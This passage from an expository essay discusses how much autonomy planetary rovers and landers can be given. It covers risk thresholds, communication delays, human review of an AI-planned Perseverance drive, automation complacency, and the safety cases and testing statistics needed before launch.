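Under the cost rule, one threshold can't suit both situations. Suppose losing the spacecraft counts as losing 1,000 days. If a false alarm causes a one-day delay, the software should stop when the probability of a serious fault is above 0.1%. If the delay is 400 days, about as long as NEAR's, the threshold rises to 29%. During a landing, a false alarm can do as much harm as a miss, as when Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct altitude. The threshold is then 50%, and even a likely fault justifies a change of plan only if the alternative gives the lander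 a better chance.

### When a loss ends the mission

Some engineers object to basing such decisions on average loss. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Averages make most sense when losses and gains can balance out over many vehicles, but most planetary missions have only one vehicle.

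Focusing only on the worst case doesn't work either. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. In the earlier example, a picture that the rover's detector clears still has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a hazard. If the mission valued the rover at 10 million days, the threshold would be one in 10 million, and the rover should never drive.

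One alternative is to cap the probability of failure and choose the best plan that stays under the cap. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, report that the people in charge of most space missions want an explicit limit of this kind. Before Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether its probability of landing safely was above a set threshold, which was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

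A cap also forces engineers to add up small risks. If *q*ₖ is the probability of failure at step *k*, the probability of failing at any point is at most the sum of these:

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k$$

If the total risk of losing a rover over 1,000 drives is capped at 5%, an average risk of 0.005% per drive is enough to meet the cap. A rover that took a 0.1% risk on every drive would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000, even though that risk may sound acceptable for a single drive.

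Supporters of expected cost can reply that a cap has much the same effect as a large penalty for failure. The method in the 2014 paper adds such a penalty to the ordinary cost and adjusts it until the resulting plan meets the cap. Suppose a rover can take a 10-day route with a 3% risk of loss or a 30-day route with a 1% risk. A cap of 2% rules out the shorter route. A penalty of more than 1,000 days for losing the rover also rules it out, because the longer route takes 20 more days and reduces the risk by two percentage points.

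This reply is convincing as mathematics, but a cap still has practical advantages. People may find it easier to agree on a 2% risk of losing a rover than on how many days the rover is worth. A published cap is also harder to adjust quietly when a plan looks too slow. If engineers instead value the rover by its remaining days, the threshold for stopping can adapt to the stage of the mission. With 1,000 days left, the rover in the first example should stop at every alarm. With 50 days left, the threshold is about 2%, so the rover should ignore an alarm that has only a 1% chance of being real.

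Whether engineers cap the probability of failure or assign a penalty to it, they need to estimate that probability, which is very hard to do from a few examples. They can sometimes decide without an exact figure by testing a range. If between one picture in 50,000 and one in 1,000 shows a hazard, the probability of a hazard after an alarm is between 0.2% and 9%. With a stopping threshold of 0.1%, stopping is right throughout that range. If the range straddled the threshold, engineers could not tell from the rule alone whether to stop.

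## What people on Earth can still decide

Stopping a rover when an alarm goes off is useful only if someone then makes a better decision than the software would have. Often the only people who can do that are on Earth, and their answer may take hours or days to arrive. They can still control much of what the rover does, but mostly before or after the moment when a decision is needed.

People can oversee a distant vehicle in four ways. They can approve a plan before the vehicle carries it out, as Perseverance's planners do when they send up waypoints. They can write rules for when it must stop and wait for instructions, such as AutoNav's rule to halt at a tilt of 25 degrees. They can decide what to do while the vehicle is paused, as Perseverance's planners did in 2024 when AutoNav found no route through complex terrain. Afterwards, they can review what happened and change the software or the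 next plan.

Advance approval covers only situations the planners thought of, and a stopping rule works only if the vehicle's sensors can measure the danger. To pause, the vehicle needs somewhere safe to wait. A review comes too late to change the decision it examines, but it can improve later ones.

### When there is time to ask

A vehicle can safely leave a decision to Earth if

$$T_{\text{safe}} > T_{\text{contact}} + T_{\text{signal}} + T_{\text{decision}}$$

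A vehicle can leave a decision to people on Earth only if the situation will stay safe until their answer arrives. The delay includes the wait until the vehicle can next contact Earth, the round trip of the signal, and the time people need to study the question and agree on an answer. If contact ends before they agree, the delay also includes the wait for the next contact. For a scientific observation, the opportunity also has to last that long.

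People on Earth can decide how a Mars rover should handle a doubtful patch of ground only if the rover stops before reaching it. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover took two and a half hours to cover 246 metres on 10 December 2025, when a signal took about 20 minutes each way. If it had sent home a picture of a doubtful patch and kept driving, it would have gone about 66 metres in the 40 minutes before a reply could arrive. A rover parked on firm ground can usually stay safe for weeks, so people can take a day or more to answer.

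A Mars landing happens too quickly for people on Earth to respond to problems. A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, a signal took more than 11 minutes each way, so even an instant reply would have arrived too late. People make their last decisions before entry, as they did when they checked whether Spirit and Opportunity had a high enough chance of landing safely.

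During a flyby, whether people on Earth can fix a problem in time depends on when it occurs. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons spacecraft was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and the spacecraft went into safe mode. Signals took about nine hours to travel to the spacecraft and back, but the team restored normal operations by 7 July. If the same pause had happened in the last hours before Pluto, the mission would have lost its best observations. Engineers had therefore programmed the spacecraft to recover from faults on its own during the encounter and continue its planned observations, instead of stopping to contact Earth.

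A lander on Europa could probably wait safely, but waiting would take time from its short mission. Suppose the lander lasts 20 days and is out of contact for 45 hours of each 85-hour orbit, and people need four hours to agree on an answer. A question that arises just after contact ends takes about 51 hours to answer, more than a tenth of the mission. For questions that arise at random times, the average is about 20 hours, including those that arise too late in a contact to be answered before it ends. The lander could do other work in the meantime, but it would not have time to refer many decisions that held up everything else.

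### Two drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers at JPL let a learned system plan part of Perseverance's route, then checked its plan before the rover moved. For 28 years, human drivers had placed the waypoints for Mars rovers, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, the engineers gave most of that job to Claude, a vision-language model made by Anthropic, which ran on Earth.

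Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope maps. It built a route from ten-metre segments, checked the draft for faults and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which the mission uses for its drives.

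The engineers ran these commands through a simulated copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to look for hazards at the rover's predicted positions. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. In one place, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than the model had. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

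The review helped partly because the human planners had ground-level pictures that the model lacked, and they used them for the one correction that Anthropic describes in detail. JPL's description of the model's inputs as the same imagery and data that human planners rely on is therefore incomplete.

NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows how people and software divided the decisions on 10 December. Human drivers planned the first short stretch from the rover's pictures of the ground ahead, and the model chose the waypoints for the rest of the route. Engineers decided whether to send the plan. As the rover drove, AutoNav chose the exact path between waypoints, but only inside areas marked on the map as "keep-in zones". JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a display in which the drivers could later replay the journey and see which paths AutoNav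 considered and why it chose one over the others.

The model therefore made real decisions about where the rover went, but had no control once the drive began. A bad waypoint could have harmed the rover only if the simulation, the drivers and AutoNav's hazard checks had all missed it.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. The engineers estimate that using the model this way would halve route-planning time, which could let the drivers fit in more drives. But that estimate comes from Anthropic's account of its own product and is based on a very small trial.

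NASA does not appear to have announced a third drive of this kind by early December 2026. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described AI route planning as something NASA was still testing. In October, JPL reported that planners on Earth select the waypoints, and it credited much of the rover's distance record to AutoNav.

### Almost two years at Bennu

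The OSIRIS-REx mission made a much larger change of plan, because its spacecraft could wait near the asteroid Bennu while people studied the surface. The University of Arizona's *An Odd Ball in Space* explains that the team had expected plenty of fairly smooth patches at least 50 metres across, covered in gravel and small pebbles. When the spacecraft arrived in late 2018, it found only a few areas without dangerous boulders, each 5 to 20 metres across. The mission had required the spacecraft to touch down within 25 metres of its target, so it could have met this requirement and still landed on a boulder.

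Moreau, Highsmith and Lauretta describe nearly two years of operations close to the asteroid Bennu before the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected its sample on 20 October 2020. In that time the team mapped the surface and compared possible sites. The guitarist and astrophysicist Brian May helped by pairing pictures taken from different angles, so that people could see the boulders and slopes in three dimensions. According to *How asteroid Bennu caught NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft by surprise*, the team chose a site called Nightingale, about 10 metres wide, and reprogrammed the spacecraft from Earth.

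The team also replaced the planned laser navigation with Natural Feature Tracking. This software uses terrain models that the team made after arrival to predict how surface features should look from the spacecraft's estimated position. It then compares the predictions with new camera images and corrects the position estimate. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) report that no spacecraft had previously used natural features in this way to guide itself to a surface.

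People still couldn't supervise the touchdown, because a signal took about 18 and a half minutes each way. The team had made the difficult judgements during a long pause beforehand, when they marked the dangerous ground on a map. Their rule for the last few minutes was that the spacecraft should back away at a height of about 5 metres if the software predicted it would touch any of that ground.

The Bennu mission is strong evidence for keeping people involved when a mission can wait. The team on Earth noticed that their assumptions were wrong, collected new data and adopted a different method, which is far more than current onboard software can do. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the spacecraft could survey the whole asteroid from a safe distance before touching it. A Europa lander that arrived without an orbiter would get its first close view of the ground on the way down.

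### The trap that Spirit's planners missed

Human approval did not keep the Spirit rover from getting stuck. Astronomy's *Spirit Rover faces circuitous route* (2009) reports that in March 2009 loose soil blocked the rover's shortest way south past a low plateau called Home Plate, so the team sent it around the side. On 8 April it stopped about 2 metres from where it would get stuck. Unexplained computer resets and other problems then kept it parked for two weeks, but the team did not use the delay to change the route because nobody knew anything was wrong with it.

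Spirit's wheels began to sink when driving resumed on 23 April. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, explain that the rover had broken through a thin crust on the side of a shallow crater 8 metres wide and sunk into the loose sand underneath. The crust looked like ordinary ground from above. Project manager John Callas called it a "perfectly camouflaged 'tiger trap'" in JPL's *Spirit Six Years of Roving Mars*.

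Lakdawalla (2009), in *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing*, describes a height map that researchers made from images Spirit had taken before it got stuck. The map showed the crater once they had removed the general slope of the area. A person looking at the images could not see the crater, so another reviewer would probably have approved the same route. A different analysis of the images might have shown the dip, although the dip alone would not have revealed that the sand in it was soft.

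The team also kept driving for several days after the first sign of trouble. On 28 April, Spirit moved only about 14 centimetres. Five more drives by 6 May moved it a few centimetres in all, and the wheels slipped more than 99% of the time. The team then stopped driving and began tests with a rover on Earth. The drives seemed more reasonable at the time, because Opportunity had escaped from sand in 2005 and the team could not see what was under the crust.

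After that, people had months to think, and they practised in a sandbox at JPL. JPL's *Team Runs Operational Test to Prepare for Extracting Spirit* describes an October rehearsal in which they judged each move of the test rover only from the data it sent back, as they would have to with Spirit on Mars. The escape attempt began in November, and one of Spirit's five working wheels failed later that month. In a January drive described in NASA's *Mission News* (2010), the wheels turned far enough to cover 30 metres on good ground, but the rover moved about 3 centimetres.

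The approaching winter then limited how long the team could keep trying. On 26 January 2010, NASA gave up on freeing Spirit and used the remaining drives to try to tilt its solar panels towards the Sun. The rover last contacted Earth on 22 March and did not answer any of more than 1,300 later commands (Rayl, 2011, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*). Spirit's situation had easily passed the waiting test, but having time to decide did not enable the team to free the rover.

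A human reviewing a learned planner's route often has much the same images as the model, so both can miss a hidden danger like the one that led to Spirit's loss. Suppose a model's route crosses a danger one time in 100, and a reviewer catches 90% of the dangers that are visible in the images. If all of them are visible, one dangerous route gets through per 1,000 plans. If half are hidden, 5.5 get through, and a second, independent reviewer with the same images would lower that only to about 5. New information, such as a picture from another angle, a height map or a measurement of wheel slip, would help more.

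Engineers are trying to give rovers some of this information. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a model trained on about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving. The data combines pictures of the ground with records of how the rover tilted and slipped there, because the ground's shape alone does not fully predict slip. Such a model might warn planners about soil like that which trapped Spirit.

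### When approval becomes routine

Reviewers may also stop looking carefully at a system that is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for faults. The participants had to catch the faults it missed. After about 20 minutes, they overlooked far more of these faults if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had kept changing. They caught them very well when watching for faults was their only job.

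Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found the same problem in experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. People also tend to follow incorrect advice from automated aids, even when they work in teams.

In most of these experiments, people worked with a system while it was running. Rover planners might do better because they have hours to examine a route and can simulate it. But they also have many other jobs to finish before the next transmission, and complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do. Planners who approve a finished route can also skip the parts that seem easy, which they would have to look at if they drew the route themselves. If a model halves the planning time, a mission should find out whether some of the saving comes from less careful checking.

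A mission team could test how well people review a rover's planned routes by occasionally adding a route with a known fault and counting how often they notice. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into their X-rays. The team would have to keep the planted routes out of the real rover's command queue, and the test would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

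People can also trust a system too little. In the earlier example of a rover that stops at every alarm, 99 alarms out of 100 were false. Operators who had dismissed dozens of false alarms might dismiss the real one as well.

Better explanations may help reviewers question a plan. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, note that science teams currently refine and verify rover routes by hand. They tested a language model that answers questions about routes that a separate program plans. The simulated rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, search the ground between them and reach its exit point. For example, a scientist can ask what would happen if the rover visited the sites in another order, and the language model reruns the planner and explains the result. The language model can't override the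 planner, and its instructions require it to base every factual claim on the user's question or a tool's output.

The language model's answers matched the planner's results 90.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful for exploring alternatives, but if the errors were independent, a reviewer who asked ten questions would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. An answer can also match the planner and still be wrong about the Moon. If the ice map is inaccurate, the planner's route will go to the wrong place, even if the language model explains that route correctly.

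### Delegation and mandatory stops

Supporters of more delegation can point to how much rovers already decide. Perseverance has used AutoNav for over 90% of its distance, while Spirit and Opportunity used an early version for only about 5% of theirs. Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, expects AI tools to help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more with less work for their operators. On a drive that long, the rover will reach ground that its planners have seen only from orbit. Its cameras then provide better information than the planners had when they approved the route, so making it stop at every doubtful rock would add delay and might not improve the decision.

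This argument is strongest on Mars, where engineers compared AutoNav's decisions with the results over many kilometres before giving the rover more freedom. A learned system on its first visit to another world has no track record there, and a mission of 20 days is too short to build much of one.

The argument for mandatory stops is that some actions can't be undone. A rover can usually reverse away from a rock, but it can't climb back up a slope that is too steep, refill a used sample tube or restore a site that its drill has contaminated. Stopping before such a step gives people a chance to use new information, as they did at Bennu. Rules for stopping also make it easier to resist trying one more drive. If Spirit's team had agreed in advance to halt after the first drive with extreme slip, they would have begun their analysis before the last five attempts, although Spirit might still not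 have escaped.

Formal rules leave many of these choices to the mission. NASA's 2021 requirements for managing space-flight projects, NPR 7120.5F, name senior officials who must approve a mission's move from one phase to the next, such as the start of operations. Spirit's team planned each attempt to free the rover, but Lakdawalla reported that NASA headquarters would next be involved in February 2010, at a review to decide whether to keep trying. ESA missions can use a European standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11C, which defines four levels of autonomy for mission execution. They range from people controlling the spacecraft from the ground to the spacecraft working out how to meet goals that people send it. Whichever level a mission uses, its team still has to decide which steps need a person's approval.

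A mandatory stop makes most sense before a step that is hard to undo, if the vehicle can wait safely and people are likely to learn something its software can't. Choosing where a Europa lander drills for its first sample could qualify. To limit the delay, the lander could send pictures of several sites during one contact, and scientists could rank them instead of approving only one. If the first site proved too hard to drill, the lander could then move to the next on the list.

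The team would also have to decide what the lander should do if no answer came. If it waited indefinitely, a single failed transmission could end the mission, but it would have to wait long enough for the approval step to be meaningful. One compromise is to wait for the next two planned contacts. If neither brought an answer, the lander could drill at the site its software ranked highest among those that met every safety limit.

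## What can be shown before launch

Before launch, a mission team must decide which choices a lander or rover may make alone, and convince a review board that the software is fit to make them. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For a learned system bound for an unvisited world, they can provide evidence for much of this argument, but none for one essential step.

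### A safety case for a rover

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole vehicle. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one directly. They also state the conditions in which the argument applies, called the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers cannot assume the system is safe outside this domain, and that they must keep the case up to date after deployment because the system may meet something that contradicts an assumption.

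Suppose a rover uses a neural network to classify the ground ahead as safe or hazardous, and the team wants to claim that hazardous ground has at most a 2% chance of ending the mission. The team expects the rover to meet 20 serious hazards, and expects a separate wheel-slip monitor to stop it in time for 90% of those the network misses. If the network misses a share *m* of hazards, the expected number of fatal errors is 20 × *m* × 0.1, or 2*m*, so *m* must be at most 1%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) develops a fuller method for breaking a whole system's safety target down into numerical requirements for its learned parts.

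The rest of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | On an unvisited world |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at most 1% of hazards is good enough | Analysis of the hazards and the slip monitor | Partly a guess |
| The test pictures represent the ground the rover will meet | Comparison with pictures and ground tests from the destination | Fails, because there are none |
| The network misses at most 1% of hazards in the test pictures | Tests by people who did not train it | Engineers can show this |
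| The network works the same way on the rover's computer | Tests on flight hardware | Engineers can show this |
| The rover stops if it leaves the stated conditions | Tests of its monitors and guardrails | Engineers can show this only for conditions they can reproduce |

The case fails at the second claim, because a low error rate on pictures from elsewhere doesn't rule out a high one on Europa. Better testing of the other four claims can't make up for this, because the top claim depends on all five. The 1% requirement is also uncertain, because it depends on the number of serious hazards along the route. If there were 100 instead of 20, the network could miss only 0.2% of them.

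A team could narrow the stated conditions, for instance by letting the rover drive only on ground it has pressed with a wheel. It could also rely more on the slip monitor. But the monitor's 90% success rate depends on how Europa's ice gives way, so evidence for that rate must also come from Europa.

### The York method and its wildfire case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a method for building such a case, with outline arguments for engineers to fill in and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence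 that the process produces.

York researchers later worked through the method for small satellites that use a neural network to detect wildfires. The dangers include missing a fire and reporting one in the wrong place. Satellites have photographed many fires, and people on the ground can confirm where they burned. A team can therefore test the network on fires from regions and seasons that were not in its training data, and use the results toVsupport the claim that the test data represent the mission. A Europa team could follow the same six stages, but at the data stage it would have to record that it could not support that claim.

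Critics of safety cases worry that people who want to launch will collect only the evidence that helps them. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent reviewers can reduce the risk of one-sided evidence if they have the authority to reject a safety case.

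Supporters reply that a safety case at least has to be about the product itself. *Safe AI* (2022) contrasts this with showing only that engineers followed good practice. It outlines a safety case for a spacecraft that lands itself on an asteroid. The case combines conventional checks of the planning software, checks of the neural networks that interpret sensor data, and monitoring in flight.

### What the standards ask for

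The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which brings together ESA, national agencies and industry, gives non-binding recommendations on learned software in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). ECSS's *Active Handbooks* still lists this edition, dated November 2024. A binding standard may follow, since ECSS (2025) includes one on machine learning in its chart of standards. ESA also has a project to test verification methods on spacecraft telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation, partly to help extend the handbook.

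How much scrutiny software needs depends on the harm it could do and on what else would prevent that harm. ECSS sorts software into four categories, from A (most critical) to D. If an error by the rover's classifier could end the mission and nothing else would prevent the loss, the classifier belongs in category B. A suitable backup program can move the classifier down to C, but the backup then belongs in B. The handbook does not cover category A, which includes software whose failure could kill people when there is no other safeguard.

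The ECSS handbook advises engineers to define the operational design domain and check that the data cover it, including its worst cases. It also advises them to test important groups of examples separately, because a good average can hide bad results on one group, such as dark pictures. The handbook lists good behaviour on unseen inputs as a strength of learned systems, but specifies in a footnote that those inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data, which engineers can't guarantee for a first mission to Europa.

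The handbook does not cover training on board a spacecraft, which it describes as unlikely in the near future, so it offers little guidance for a rover that refits its classifier on Europa using a few examples. It also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML," so a neural network that detects unfamiliar ground would be a poor main safeguard for another neural network.

NPR 7150.2D, which contains NASA's binding rules for software, took effect in March 2022 and expires in March 2027 (NASA, 2022). An online handbook combines these rules with the agency's software safety standard and explains how to meet them (NASA, 2026). The handbook's page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, states that all the requirements in NPR 7150.2 still apply to learned software. It recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and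 risk controls. It also warns that there is no proven way to certify AI for such uses, so the approval rests on judgement.

Testers of hand-written software check that their tests exercise its branches, but a simple network runs the same code for every picture. NASA therefore asks engineers to show that each part of the network affects its output. ECSS describes a similar measure, the number of the network's units that become active during the tests. A test set could activate every unit without including any ice like Europa's, so full coverage would not show that the network could classify that ice.

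*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) presents two scales from 1 to 9, developed by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the US National Reconnaissance Office. One measures how mature the autonomy is, and the other measures how far people have good reason to trust it. At readiness level 6, the software has passed tests with normal and abnormal inputs representative of the conditions it will meet. Level 7 requires a demonstration in the final environment or a close imitation, and level 9 requires success on several missions.

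On the trust scale, a system must satisfy its designer, then a tester, then an operator in increasingly realistic conditions, and finally the wider community of operators. A high trust level with a low readiness level is a sign of overconfidence. The scales show how little can be established before a first mission, though they set no minimum for launch. Strictly, a classifier for Europa could not reach even level 6, because nobody knows which inputs are representative.

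### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers can find the highest *p* that would still give a perfect record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* faultless trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a rate under 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 faultless trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

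The Aerospace Corporation ran eight tests with control hardware before its neural network steered a satellite. Even if all eight succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, InnoCube's 13 successful turns in December are consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%. The rover in the previous section could accept only a 0.005% risk per drive, and engineers would need about 60,000 faultless drives to show that it met that limit.

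These figures assume that the trials are the only evidence. Known physics also supports InnoCube's controller, but no comparable theory supports a classifier for Europa's surface, so the classifier's safety case depends much more on the trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team cuts 50 pictures from each of 60 sites, it has 3,000 pictures, but a network that makes a mistake on one picture will often repeat it on others from the same site. For sites with *k* pictures each and a correlation *r* between results at the same site, the number of independent trials is roughly

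$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 pictures provide as much evidence as about 118 independent ones, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below about 2.5%, not 0.1%. Testing is harder when hazards are rare, because the team needs about 300 independent hazards to show that the rover's classifier misses at most 1% of them, and pictures of safe ground don't count.

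### What simulated trials add

A simulator can easily supply thousands of trials, but they count only as far as the simulator is right. Let *q* be the share of mission situations that it gets wrong enough to affect the result. In the worst case, the system fails in all of them, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-q)\,p_{\text{sim}} + q$$

where *p*_sim is the failure rate in situations that the simulator gets right. A million faultless runs would put *p*_sim below about 0.0003%. If *q* is 5%, however, the bound is still about 5%, and another million runs would hardly change it. Schiaparelli's simulator understated how violently the lander would swing under its parachute, so running it more often would have made engineers more confident without making the landing safer.

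Engineers can estimate *q* best for the spacecraft itself. ECSS notes that detailed simulators, which run the real flight software and model the satellite's equipment, usually produce data close to real data, though the remaining difference is hard to measure. Engineers can use real measurements to correct the simulator if they have them, but for the surface of Europa they would have to wait until after landing to get them.

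Training in simulation adds another source of error. NASA warns that a model learned from simulated data is a model of a model, so the errors compound. Testing the network in the same simulator would not reveal the simulator's errors, because the test would rely on the same mistaken assumptions as the training.

Mathematical proof can replace some trials. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within safe bounds for every input in a given range, or that a small change to a picture cannot change its label. In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues report that these methods are still limited to small problems and short periods. A proof that a label won't change also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a network could wrongly label a patch of weak ice as safe under every small change in brightness.

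Supporters of few-shot learners claim that these systems can adapt to a world they have never seen. Each world therefore counts as only one test of that claim, however many pictures the team takes there. Even ten real worlds without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 26%, and engineers have labelled surface pictures from far fewer than ten.

### Evidence from 203 papers

Published work on reinforcement learning still relies mostly on simulation. Lu and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2026 and selected 203 papers in which learning affected a spacecraft's decisions or researchers studied how to deploy it. They assigned each paper to one main type of test and counted papers about the same experiment as a single demonstration, to avoid counting one success several times.

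Some results on generalisation are encouraging. In one study in the review, a learned controller adapted to disturbing forces that were not in its training. But Lu and colleagues point out that testing a system under random conditions is different from designing it for the worst case. Suppose a simulated rover completes 990 of 1,000 drives on randomly chosen soils, and all ten failures happen on the softest soil. Its success rate is 99%, but if the real ground is that soft, it may fail on every drive.

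They also caution that a learned system's results often depend on the conventional software around it. If a guardrail corrects a network's mistakes, a good result is evidence that the two work well together. Engineers who moved the network to a vehicle with a different guardrail would need to test it again.

### The trust gap

Hobbs and colleagues describe the lack of flight evidence as a "trust gap". Nobody trusts learned systems enough to give them the extensive testing that trust would require. In their 2022 paper, they explain that mission teams are reluctant to fly a prototype just to test it because a flight is expensive and a mistake could cause a collision that fills an orbit with debris. But tests on the ground can't fully reproduce conditions in space. Jones and Stafford report that a US government partnership wants a safe environment for developing and testing autonomous space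 systems.

**Low-stakes flights.** A team can begin with a task where failure does little harm. Early experiments have concentrated on turning satellites, which is simpler and safer than moving them. Hobbs and colleagues describe how two satellites could practise riskier manoeuvres by staying 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as if they were one kilometre apart. Low-stakes flights can reveal faults that simulations leave out, such as InnoCube's unresponsive wheels.

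However, a low-stakes task often differs from the one that matters. Turning a satellite correctly is almost no evidence that a system can recognise weak ice. The most useful rehearsal for Europa would be on another icy moon, but that would itself be a major, high-stakes mission.

A learned system can also run silently in flight, making decisions without carrying them out while the existing software controls the vehicle. Operators then compare its choices with what happened. The AEGIS team used a version of this, letting the software carry out more and more of the steps in planning an observation before allowing it to make one. Hobbs and colleagues note that a silent program could still interfere with other software or corrupt data, but they think good engineering can usually prevent this.

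A harder problem is that a silent system's decisions are never carried out. If it would have turned left and the rover went right, nobody learns whether the left-hand route was safe. The test also can't show whether the system's errors would build up, with each bad turn leading to a more difficult position. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar criticism of ground tests that use recorded data. Silent running is therefore better for testing a classifier, whose labels can be checked wherever the rover drives, than for testing a system that steers. Even for a classifier, it provides few checks of terrain the rover avoids.

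Operators can give a system more freedom in steps as its record improves. During a field test in Chile's Atacama Desert, an ESA team watched an autonomous rover perform as expected for several days, then began giving it more complex tasks. Perseverance's engineers similarly raised AutoNav's tilt limit in stages, though AutoNav is hand-written software.

A good record on easy tasks can make people overconfident about harder ones. Crossing 300 flat patches safely is little evidence that a rover can handle slopes, so engineers need new trials each time the task gets harder. A short mission may not have time for them.

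Systems that keep learning are especially hard to promote in this way, because each update creates a version with no track record. Operators could return an updated system to silent running until it has passed enough new trials, but showing that it fails less than 10% of the time takes 29 trials without a failure. A lander that drilled ten samples in its whole mission could not complete that many.
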